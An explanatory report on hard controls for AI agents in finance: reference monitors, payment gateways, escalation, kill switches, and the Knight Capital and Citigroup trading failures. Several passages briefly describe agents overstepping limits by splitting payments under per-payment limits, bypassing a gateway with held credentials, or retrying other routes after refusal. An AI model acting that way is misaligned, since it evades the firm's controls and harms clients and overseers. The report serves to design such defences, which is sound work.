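# Enforceable safeguards for AI agents in finance: which technical controls can guarantee institutional rules

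## What a guarantee means and where a control can sit

Banks, brokers and payment firms have begun to let AI agents prepare, and in some cases carry out, payments, trades and client work. An AI agent is software built on a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and making tool calls, which are structured requests to other systems, such as "pay this payee this amount". Firms need their agents to follow institutional rules, which are constraints set by law, the firm's own policy, risk limits or what a client has authorised. There are many ways to make an agent likely to follow such a rule, but far fewer can guarantee it, and those depend on assumptions that somebody at the firm has to keep true.

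### From text to payment

A language model only produces text. When an agent pays an invoice, ordinary software gives the model a goal, the invoice and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a short block of text in a fixed format that names one tool and specifies the payee, amount, currency and reference. Another program parses that block, calls the bank's payment interface with the firm's credentials and returns the bank's response to the model, which then chooses its next call. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this cycle into five stages (perceive, plan, act, reflect, learn) and puts permission checks before and after each tool call. The model only proposes the payment, and the conventional software that carries it out is code the firm can read, test and change.

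In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe a live system of this kind in consumer credit. Their agents ran know-your-customer checks, the identity checks a lender makes on new applicants. They report that the agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day, whereas manual processing had taken several days.

Such systems are already common, at least as pilots. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Among respondents, 52% reported using agentic AI, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. The share was 57% among financial technology companies and 45% among traditional institutions. The true share across the industry may well be lower, because firms volunteered for the survey and assessed their own adoption,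 and many were small.

In its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found little evidence of generative AI trading with full autonomy. One large bank in the report runs an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and drafts detection rules around the clock, but the bank's analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. Supervisors have left much of the design of such controls to the firms. For example, the model risk guidance that US banking agencies revised in April 2026 excludes agentic AI, as Guda and colleagues point out.

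### Hard controls, soft controls and guarantees

Take a treasury agent at a small broker. It pays suppliers' invoices and releases clients' withdrawals, under five rules:

1. No payment above $50,000 goes out without a second approver.
2. Payments go to approved payees only.
3. Payments total at most $200,000 a day.
4. The firm pays only for goods it has received.
5. The agent treats clients fairly.

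The quickest way to apply all five rules is to write them into the agent's instructions. Instructions are a soft control, meaning they make a violation less likely but don't block it. Training the model to respect limits and showing a warning on a screen are also soft controls. A hard control is a check outside the model that gives the same result for the same inputs and blocks any action that fails. For the first rule, this could be a small gateway program between the agent and the bank. If a payment is above 50,000, the gateway looks for a recorded approval and refuses to forward the payment if it finds none. A learned monitor, which is a model trained to judge whether an action breaks a rule, falls between the two. A firm can set it up to block actions, but it will sometimes misjudge a violation and let it through.

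A guarantee is a statement that a rule cannot be broken as long as named assumptions hold. For the first rule, the guarantee would be roughly that no payment above $50,000 leaves the account without a second person's approval, provided that every payment passes through the gateway, the agent can neither alter the gateway nor forge an approval, and the gateway's code is correct. An engineer or auditor can check each assumption. If one turns out to be false, the guarantee no longer holds, but the firm knows which assumption to fix.

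Testing an instruction provides weaker assurance than a guarantee. Suppose the agent receives the first rule in its instructions and obeys it in all of 1,000 trials. If the trials are independent and resemble real use, the firm can conclude with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than about 0.3% of the time, because a system with that failure rate would pass 1,000 trials in a row about one time in twenty. At 200 large payments a week, a 0.3% failure rate would still mean a violation about every twelve days. The calculation also assumes that nobody chooses inputs to make the agent fail, though in finance somebody usually has a reason to do so.

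### The reference monitor

The US Air Force faced this problem half a century ago, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and asked a panel how to make that safe. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the panel's findings. The panel worried most about malicious users who had legitimate access and could write programs to subvert the operating system from within. Designers of commercial systems had assumed that violations would be accidental and had built their controls accordingly. The Air Force and others had assigned "tiger teams" to break into systems, and the teams had succeeded in every case the panel knew of. Even a failed attempt, the panel thought, would only have left the system's security unknown. The panel also thought that adding protection to a finished system would not work.

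The remedy was the reference monitor, a single component that stands between every program and everything the program might try to reach, and that allows or refuses each attempt according to a table of authorisations. It must meet three conditions: the system always invokes it, it is tamper-proof, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A treasury agent, unlike a hostile programmer, may do harm without any hostile intent, for example by misreading an invoice. But the three conditions carry over almost unchanged, because the gateway only has to refuse a forbidden payment, whatever led to the request.

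The first condition is now usually called complete mediation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it as a design principle, requiring that every access to every object be checked for authority. For an agent, it means that every action of the governed kind goes through the check and no other route exists. Other routes are easy to leave open. An agent that can run code and holds the bank credentials can bypass the gateway and call the bank directly. Guda and colleagues found a similar problem in their own deployment. The firm's access system could not issue credentials for one narrow task, so the agents ran on service accounts with far more permissions than any single task required. Knight Capital had trading limits in 2012, but nothing connected them to the orders going out.

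Tamper-proofing covers the gateway's inputs as well as its code. The gateway's decisions depend on the list of approved payees, the $50,000 figure, the record of approvals and the clock that determines when a new day begins. An agent that can write to any of these can change a decision without touching the code.

Anderson's third condition is why the check has to sit outside the model. A program that compares two numbers and looks up a name in a list may be a few hundred lines long, and a careful reviewer can examine all of it. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a language model with billions of parameters. Better methods of analysis could change this, but for now a model that checks its own actions or another model's cannot meet the condition.

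Sometimes the gateway cannot finish a check, for example because the payee list does not load. A gateway that fails closed refuses the action in that case. Saltzer and Schroeder's related principle of fail-safe defaults is to base decisions on permission, so that anything not expressly allowed is forbidden. The second rule therefore uses a list of approved payees, since a list of banned ones would let every unknown account through. Failing closed can also block legitimate payments, and a missed payroll or a late margin payment can do more damage than most wrong payments. Firms therefore often combine refusal with escalation, which means holding the action until a person approves or rejects it.

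### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor has limits. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies these limits for monitors that watch a system step by step and whose only power is to stop it when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls, reference monitors and the payment gateway are all of this type.

Schneider represents each possible run of a system as a sequence of steps, finite or infinite. A monitor observes the run in progress and nothing else. It has no information about the future or about other runs that might have happened. It follows that a policy can have such a monitor only if there is a test p on runs with these features:

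- The system satisfies the policy exactly when each of its runs, taken singly, passes p.
- If a finite run fails p, then every continuation of it fails p as well.
- If any run fails p, then some finite opening part of that run already fails.

A policy that meets all three is a safety property, a rule of the form "this never happens" whose violation becomes evident at a definite moment. Schneider showed that monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties, but not all of them.

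Schneider describes monitors as automata, machines that hold a current state and update it with each step they read. If the automaton has no permitted move for the next step, the monitor stops the run. For the third rule, the daily limit, the state is the total paid so far today. When that total is $157,000, the monitor allows a payment of $40,000, which brings the total to $197,000, but stops the run if the next payment is $45,000. Basin et al. (2012) note that monitors can enforce access rules that depend on history in this way.

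The second feature in the list has a less obvious effect on the fourth rule. Suppose the firm pays a supplier on Monday and the goods arrive on Thursday. On Monday, the monitor has to decide whether to allow the payment without knowing whether the goods will arrive. If "paid and never delivered" is unacceptable, it has to refuse every payment that comes before delivery, even when the goods would have arrived. The rule it can enforce is therefore "receive first, then pay", which rules out all prepayment and may be stricter than the firm wanted. Schneider notes that a stricter policy always enforces a looser one but also forbids some acceptable behaviour, as would a gateway that kept the first four rules by refusing every payment.

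A duty to act is even harder to enforce. US banks generally have 30 days from detecting a suspicious transaction to file a suspicious-activity report with the authorities. A duty to file eventually would not be a safety property, because any run without a report could still go on to include one. The deadline makes it a safety property, because a breach can be identified when day 30 ends. Schneider treats a maximum waiting time for a resource in the same way. Yet a monitor that can only stop actions cannot enforce the deadline. On day 29 it can block every payment the agent proposes, but that will not get the report filed. Basin et al. refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

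Firms meet these duties by other means, such as a timer that alerts a compliance officer on day 20. A monitor that can insert its own actions can also enforce some rules beyond safety properties, and could file a prepared form. Someone still has to write a truthful report, because blocking actions cannot produce one.

### Sorting the five rules

The five rules require checks to read different information, so they also differ in how much the firm has to trust besides the gateway.

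| Rule | What the check needs | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Second approver above $50,000 | The call alone, with the approval attached | The approver is a different person, and the agent cannot forge the approval |
| 2. Approved payees only | The call alone, against a fixed list | The agent cannot edit the list |
| 3. At most $200,000 a day | Stored state: today's total | Every payment updates the total |
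| 4. Pay only for goods received | An outside fact: a delivery record | Whoever records deliveries does so truthfully |
| 5. Treat clients fairly | Judgment | No fixed test settles the question |

The first two rules are as close to a complete guarantee as a firm is likely to get. The third requires the gateway to keep a running total, which adds new ways to fail. If two payments of $40,000 arrive together when the total is $157,000, and the gateway checks both before updating the total, both will pass and the day's total will reach $237,000. To prevent this, the gateway has to check and update the total in one operation. Cumulative limits matter because an agent can split a $90,000 invoice into two payments of $45,000, each of which satisfies the first rule.

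The fourth rule is the first whose guarantee depends on the world outside the computer. The gateway can verify with certainty that a delivery record exists, but not that the crates reached the warehouse. If the record is false, a hard control that relies on it will give the wrong answer every time. Outdated information causes similar errors. In the deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, a superseded policy remained in the agents' document store, so the agents kept demanding extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. Internal audits and monitoring of the live system found failures of this kind that adversarial testing had missed.

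A gateway cannot enforce the whole of the fifth rule, which requires fair treatment of clients. It can enforce parts of the rule, for instance by requiring the agent to release withdrawals in the order in which clients asked for them, but an agent could respect that order and still give some clients worse explanations or slower help. Judging whether a client was treated fairly also often means asking how the agent would have treated someone else in the same position, which a monitor cannot determine from the one run it observes. Schneider's example of a policy that such a monitor cannot enforce, the flow of secret information from one variable to another, has the same problem. For rules like this, a firm has to rely on soft controls, learned monitors and human judgment, and should not describe the result as a guarantee.

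### Where the check goes

An enforcement point is the place where a system blocks or allows an action. Instructions and training act inside the model, where there is no enforcement point. The natural place for one is the gateway between the agent and its tools, because the full call, the agent's identity and the history of its earlier calls are all available there. However, the gateway can't control actions that bypass it.

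A limit inside the receiving system, at the bank or in the firm's own payment software, covers more routes because it applies to the agent, to staff and to any forgotten script that can still send payments. But less information is available there, since a bank can see the amount and the account but not the delivery record. Schneider showed that several monitors in a row enforce all of their policies together, so a firm can have the bank enforce the daily limit while the gateway checks deliveries. For agents that handle customers' money, the Financial Stability Board suggests going further by requiring dual authorisation above a set value and denying the agent direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute each transaction.

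It also recommends an audit trail of agents' transactions. A log doesn't prevent a bad transaction, but it may help the firm recover money or find the fault if the entries can be traced to decisions. Guda and colleagues' deployment logged tool calls, but nobody could trace them to the corresponding decisions.

### Separation of duty

Dual authorisation is older than AI agents. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) argued that computer security had concentrated on the military problem of keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records. It described two long-standing commercial controls. In a well-formed transaction, staff can change the books only through approved procedures that keep the accounts consistent. Under separation of duty, different people carry out the different parts of an operation,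 such as authorising a purchase, recording the arrival of the goods and authorising the payment, so fraud requires at least two people to collude. The first and fourth rules of the treasury agent come from this tradition, and both depend on the parties being independent of each other. If the same agent records deliveries and requests payments, the delivery record is no longer a check on the payment. Giving the two jobs to two agents built on the same model may not help much, because a document that misleads one could well mislead the other.

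## Knight Capital, 2012: trading limits that were not connected to the orders

Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required US brokers that send orders straight to a stock exchange to run something like the treasury agent's gateway. The requirement, Rule 15c3-5, is usually called the market access rule. It already applied to Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, when Knight's faulty software bought and sold billions of dollars of shares on 1 August 2012. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where those trades collected, but its systems kept sending orders long after the account had passed that limit.

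### The market access rule

Before the rule, some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders to an exchange under the broker's identifier without going through the broker's systems. In the extreme form, called "naked" access, nobody checked the orders first, although the broker was legally responsible for them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) describes a malfunctioning algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, 120,000 orders worth $720 million have gone out. The SEC concluded that checks had to run before an order reached the market.

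The rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires controls that reject an order if it would take a customer past a preset credit limit or the broker past a preset capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look erroneous because their price or size is out of range or they seem to duplicate earlier orders. They must block orders that would break a legal condition for entering the market, such as a ban on trading a particular security, and restrict use of the trading systems to people and accounts the broker has authorised.

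These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for some legal checks that another registered broker is better placed to make. SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the broker may use tools from an exchange or an independent vendor, but only the broker may adjust them. This requirement serves as tamper-proofing because it bars customers from raising their own credit limits. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

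The rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to prevent bad orders, not a guarantee that they will, and the broker uses its own judgement to set each limit. SEC staff expect the broker to be able to show why it chose a limit and how that limit meaningfully reduces its exposure.

### The morning of 1 August

This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The fault was in SMARS, Knight's automated order router, which received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's trading platform and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. A parent order for 1,000 shares might become ten child orders for 100 shares each.

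Knight was preparing SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange retail-order programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The new code also reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Originally, a counter added up the shares bought or sold and stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg, if activated, would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

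Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check it.

When the retail orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers processed them correctly. The eighth still had Power Peg, which the reused flag activated. That server then sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

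Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Parent orders sent to those servers then activated Power Peg there too, setting off the same endless stream of orders.

| 1 August 2012 | SEC's figure |
|---|---|
| Customer orders that set off the fault | 212 |
| Child orders sent | Millions |
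| Executions | More than 4 million, in 154 stocks |
| Shares traded | More than 397 million |
| Duration | About 45 minutes |
| Unwanted holdings | About $3.5 billion net, in 80 stocks |
| Unwanted short positions (shares sold but not owned) | About $3.15 billion net, in 74 stocks |
| Knight's eventual loss | More than $460 million |
| Civil penalty | $12 million |

In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. According to the SEC (2013) announcement, this was the agency's first case under the market access rule. Besides paying the penalty, Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls.

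### Why the limit and the warnings failed

The $2 million limit applied to the gross position, meaning holdings plus short positions, in Knight's 33 Account. This account temporarily held several kinds of position, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order, and the surplus trades went there. By the end, the unwanted positions had reached about $6.65 billion gross, over 3,000 times the limit, but no program compared the account with its limit before SMARS sent the next order. Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders automatically.

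Knight relied mainly on a screen called PMON, which displayed positions after trades had happened. It raised no alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. At busy times it also ran late and gave inaccurate figures. Senior staff saw positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but the account mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

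From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails about certain orders for pre-market trading. The emails referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the missing code. But it had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. An alert needs someone whose job is to act on it, and even then, a warning that a user can dismiss is a soft control, as Citigroup found in 2022.

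Most of Knight's automatic checks came before SMARS. Its customer interface and order management system both screened orders for errors, and the 212 parent orders were legitimate. The errors began when SMARS created the child orders, and there were no adequate checks between SMARS and the exchanges. In reference monitor terms, Knight lacked complete mediation, because SMARS created the harmful orders after the enforcement point. One check, a cap on how far an order's price could stray from the market, carried over from parent to child orders. It did not apply to orders, including the 212, that arrived before the market opened and were bound for the opening auction.

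Annual review should have exposed these gaps. In its first assessment under the rule, Knight mostly listed its controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or notice that PMON could not stop an order. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. In 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, because of a drafting error that nobody caught.

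### What a working limit would have guaranteed

A limit that holds must count orders that are still waiting to trade as well as positions the firm already has. Knight's limits for some of its trading groups left those orders out. Let *P* be the gross value of the firm's positions, *Q* the value of orders sent but not yet filled or cancelled, *v* the value of the next order and *L* the limit. The check allows the order only if

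*P* + *Q* + *v* ≤ *L*.

When an order trades, its value moves from *Q* to *P*, and the sum stays the same. A cancellation lowers the sum. Only a new order can raise it, and the check rejects any order that would take it above *L*. The position therefore cannot pass the limit, however many orders the router sends. Suppose the limit is $2 million, the firm holds $1.5 million and another $400,000 of orders are waiting. The check rejects a new $200,000 order. A check that counted only the $1.5 million would accept it, and the position could reach $2.1 million.

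The guarantee assumes that every order passes through the check, that the check receives accurate data on fills and cancellations, and that orders trade at no more than the value the check assigned them. Later price changes can still push the value of an existing position above the limit. A practical version would also have to allow orders that reduce a position, because otherwise a firm at its limit could not sell its holdings.

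Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes. If the 33 Account's limit had been able to block SMARS, it would probably have done so within seconds, even if the fault built up slowly at first. The positions would still have exceeded the limit somewhat, because trades reached that account only after they had happened. Knight needed the check on outgoing orders to cap the total strictly.

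The size of the cap also matters. A broker as large as Knight would have needed a firm-wide limit far above $2 million to do its normal business. With a hypothetical limit of $500 million, the fault would have run for three to four minutes at the average rate before reaching it. Knight lost roughly 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. The same percentage of $500 million is $35 million, a serious loss but less than a tenth of Knight's. The cap limits the loss only indirectly, by limiting the position. Shares that a firm owns can't lose more than their full value, but a short position can lose more than its starting value if the price keeps rising.

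Any exposure limit would still have let the eighth server buy and sell shares that no customer had ordered, up to the cap. A firm-wide cap would then have blocked legitimate customer orders too. Many of Knight's erroneous orders were also short sales that it had not marked as such, and it had not first arranged to borrow the shares. Each of these orders could have been small enough to pass any size limit, so catching them requires a separate check of the legal conditions for a short sale.

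The SEC did point to a check that comes closer to testing whether orders are correct, which is to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that entered it. If a customer asks for 500 shares, the child orders that have traded or are still waiting should never add up to more than 500. This check would have stopped the fault at the first parent order it completed. However, the check still depends on the parent order being right. If an AI agent misreads a client's request for 500 shares and enters an order for 5,000, child orders totalling 5,000 will pass.

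### Kill switches

A kill switch stops a system from sending more orders and often cancels those still waiting. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when the router malfunctioned, and its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

A kill switch lets harm build up until someone or something triggers it. The damage is roughly the rate at which it accumulates multiplied by the time before the system stops. At Knight's average rate, a person who took five minutes to notice the problem, decide and act would have left the firm with about $740 million of unwanted positions. Hesitation is understandable, because SMARS carried at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares and switching it off would also have halted customers' legitimate orders. With an exposure limit, nobody has to make that decision during a crisis.

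An automatic trigger shortens the delay. Knight had one that shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded set profit-and-loss limits. But a trigger based on losses acts only after the firm has lost money, and stopping new orders leaves the existing positions in place. For an AI agent, the switch has to work outside the model, by closing the gateway or cancelling the agent's credentials, because instructing the agent to stop does not guarantee that it will. The switch is most useful for faults that no limit was designed to catch, such as a long run of small, individually permitted payments to the wrong suppliers.

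The EU's rules are more specific about these mechanisms. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which has applied to algorithmic trading since 2018, requires firms to have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. Firms must also set pre-trade limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages sent. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must shut itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This measure is well suited to a loop like Knight's. The US rule does not explicitly require a kill switch or a cap on repeated executions, although its requirement to reject duplicate orders overlaps with such a cap.

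### From trading scripts to AI agents

Like the payment gateway's checks, a pre-trade limit does not depend on the reason for an order, so it works the same way whether the order comes from a leftover function from 2003, a tired trader or a language model that has misunderstood a client. SEC staff say the market access rule covers all orders, whether entered by hand or generated by a computer, and requires automated checks once any electronic system is involved in executing a trade. A broker could not meet the rule for an agent's orders just by having an employee approve each one.

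Knight's router, SMARS, repeated a single mistake very quickly, whereas an agent whose request is refused may try another account or tool. A cumulative limit therefore has to cover every account and route the agent can use. SEC staff make a related point that brokers with separate control systems for different exchanges must coordinate them.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body that oversees US brokers, discussed the risks of AI agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). It was the first edition to do so, according to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The relevant chapter, FINRA's *GenAI*, warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority a user meant to give them. Their many-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace, and they may mishandle sensitive data or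 lack specialist knowledge. The chapter also lists the risk that a badly designed reward function could lead agents to decisions that harm investors or markets, along with familiar problems of generative AI such as bias and invented facts.

FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put human oversight, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. These suggestions are for firms to use in their own planning and don't specify which restrictions must block an action. FINRA adds that its existing rules are meant to be technologically neutral and still apply. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post on FINRA's website in early 2026, senior FINRA executive Ruppert reports that member firms are moving from discussing agents to early practical use, and that the types they are exploring include agents that analyse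 markets, devise trading strategies and carry out the trades. The post also creates no new requirements.

For an agent that trades on an exchange, the binding obligation to block excessive orders still comes from the 2010 rule. Compliance remains uneven. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* lists among FINRA's latest findings that some firms had set unreasonable credit and capital limits. A limit set far too high can be connected to every order and still prevent very little. The rule also covers only securities orders, so it does not require the small broker to limit the invoices and withdrawals its treasury agent pays.

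## Citigroup, 2022: warnings a person can dismiss and blocks that hold

Knight Capital had a limit that could not stop an order, but ten years later Citigroup's London trading firm had several hard blocks that could, along with many warnings that a trader could dismiss in one click. On 2 May 2022 a mistaken order triggered both. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of it, but the trader dismissed the warnings and the remaining $196 billion went on to the firm's trading system.

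Two UK regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The details below come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

### A number in the wrong field

A client had asked Citigroup to sell futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares worldwide. To offset part of the resulting risk, a trader planned to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The tool traders could use to work out the basket's contents was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order management system.

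PTE accepted the size of a basket in dollars or in index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so PTE created a basket of 349 stocks worth about $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

Several fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader checked only one, which normally showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's index price. The price feed was down that morning, so PTE used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, and the trader, who expected to see 58 million, carried on. If PTE had failed closed, it would have refused to continue without a price.

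At 08:56, PTE opened a warning box with 711 messages in a single list. Only 18 lines were visible at once, and the trader could proceed without scrolling through the rest. According to the PRA, traders could override the soft blocks listed in 646 of the messages but not the hard blocks listed in the other 65. The trader could either cancel the whole basket or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them.

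One of the hidden messages, at the bottom of the list, concerned the value of the whole basket, for which the desk had a soft limit of $100 million. Because of the missing price data, the message showed only that PTE could not find the value.

After the override, a second box appeared for final confirmation. This one showed the number of remaining orders (291) and their total value (about $196 billion), and the trader clicked "OK".

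| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended | not stated | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Released after the override and confirmation | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart, the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Reached the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
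| Suspended by CitiSmart during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was spreading its sales over the day, which helps explain why so little of the $189 billion reached the market. Even so, within five minutes an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen and saw a large and growing short position where there should have been a long one. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

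Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of £61.6 million. Both fines included a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine covered weaknesses going back to 2018 that the regulator had repeatedly warned the firm about.

### Two safeguards on one order

The incident allows a direct comparison of hard and soft controls because both acted on the same basket, entered by the same trader, within minutes. The hard blocks stopped every order that exceeded their limits, while the soft blocks stopped none.

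The hard blocks would have stopped the same orders from any trader, because of how they were designed. One dismissed soft block does not show how often traders ignore such warnings. Traders may have read warnings and cancelled orders on other days, but regulators rarely publish notices about mistakes caught in time. The warning box was also badly designed, and a single line giving the basket's value might have worked better. The second box is some evidence against this, since it plainly showed $196 billion and the trader still accepted it. The comparison between hard and soft blocks was also not randomized, because the hard blocks applied to the largest orders.

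The hard blocks also had a serious gap, because they limited each stock order to $2 billion and 200 million shares but set no limit on the basket as a whole. With 349 stocks, a basket could in principle have reached $698 billion without exceeding the dollar limit on any single order. A treasury agent that splits a large invoice into small payments gets around a per-payment limit in the same way.

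Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the value of a whole basket since 2013, but the firm had never extended it to London. The New York limit was $4 billion by the time of the incident, and the FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup added one in London eleven days after the incident and cut the limit for each stock to $250 million. A $4 billion limit is still almost 70 times the size of the basket that the trader meant to sell, so a smaller typing error could pass.

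The protection a hard block gives also depends on who can change its threshold. CitiSmart suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it again until after the incident. The PRA also found that traders had changed a maximum-size setting in another of the firm's systems 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that Citigroup's policy required. A limit that traders cannot override when placing an order gives little protection if they can raise it beforehand.

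The team that normally monitored the desk's orders was on leave, and another team was covering. CitiSmart sent an information alert for each of the 284 incoming orders above $25 million, but these alerts did not hold up the orders. It also suspended 242 orders, which then could not trade unless somebody released them. The covering team escalated neither the alerts nor the suspensions. While the market fell, it was calling other desks and checking the news to find out why. The alerts therefore had no effect, but the suspensions held back $163 billion of orders even though nobody was dealing with them.

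A separate monitoring team also responded too late, because its software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering team at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

### What escalation guarantees

Human approval of an AI agent's actions can work like an information alert or like a suspension. If the agent notifies an employee and proceeds unless the employee objects, an action can go through unreviewed because the employee is absent or careless. Escalation suspends the action until an authorised person approves it.

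This guarantees the firm that no governed action goes ahead without a recorded decision. The guarantee depends on the same assumptions as any gateway check, and it also requires the system to treat no response as a refusal and to carry out only the action the person approved.

The guarantee also depends on what triggers escalation. A rule to escalate every payment above $50,000 is a fixed test on the tool call, so the gateway will catch every such payment. But a rule to escalate whenever the agent is unsure can miss errors, because an agent that has misread an invoice may still be confident. A learned monitor used as the trigger will also miss some cases. With either of these triggers, the firm can guarantee a recorded decision only for the actions that are escalated, which may not include the dangerous ones.

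Escalating a decision to a person does not guarantee a good decision. The Citigroup trader who clicked "OK" was authorised to do so, and the order's true value was on the screen. But the trader had also made the mistake, and already believed that the basket was worth $58 million. A second approver, who had not typed the number, would have had less reason to share that belief. This is the practical argument for separation of duty in approvals.

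A second approver still needs accurate information from a source other than the agent. Suppose the treasury agent misreads a $6,000 invoice as $60,000 and repeats the error in its summary for the approver. If the approver compares the payment only with the summary, the amounts will match. The gateway should therefore take the payee and amount from the tool call and display them next to the original invoice and the firm's own delivery record.

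### How well people review

People who check a machine's work tend to accept its mistakes, which is called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this effect with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so training did not remove the problem. The trial was small, and forming a diagnosis is a different task from approving a payment.

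Reviewers also miss more when there is little to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that many of these misses were hasty keystrokes, because people made far fewer errors when they could correct their last answer. A trader who clicks "OK" out of habit could be making the same kind of error, which suggests that giving approvers a short time to withdraw an approval would help.

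The number of requests matters too. In a study of 112 primary care clinicians, *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017), Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. The study was observational, so patients who prompted many reminders may have differed in other ways, and some reminders may have deserved to be ignored. Tired clinicians dismissed the reminders and carried on, but the quickest way for a tired payment approver to clear the queue is to approve the requests.

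None of these studies measured approvals of AI agents in finance, so their percentages do not apply directly. But they give firms a reason to measure how often their own reviewers miss errors before relying on those reviewers' approvals. If reviewers handle 200 escalated payments a day, 1% of those payments are wrong, and reviewers miss 30% of the wrong ones, about three wrong payments a week will be approved and sent.

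### The arithmetic of review

The review workload depends on how many actions the agents propose, what share the firm escalates and how long each review takes. If the agents propose 10,000 actions a day and the firm escalates 2% of them, people must review 200. At three minutes each, that takes 10 hours. The next table shows the effect of changing the share escalated, both for a firm that adds reviewers to keep three minutes per action and for one that keeps total review time at 10 hours.

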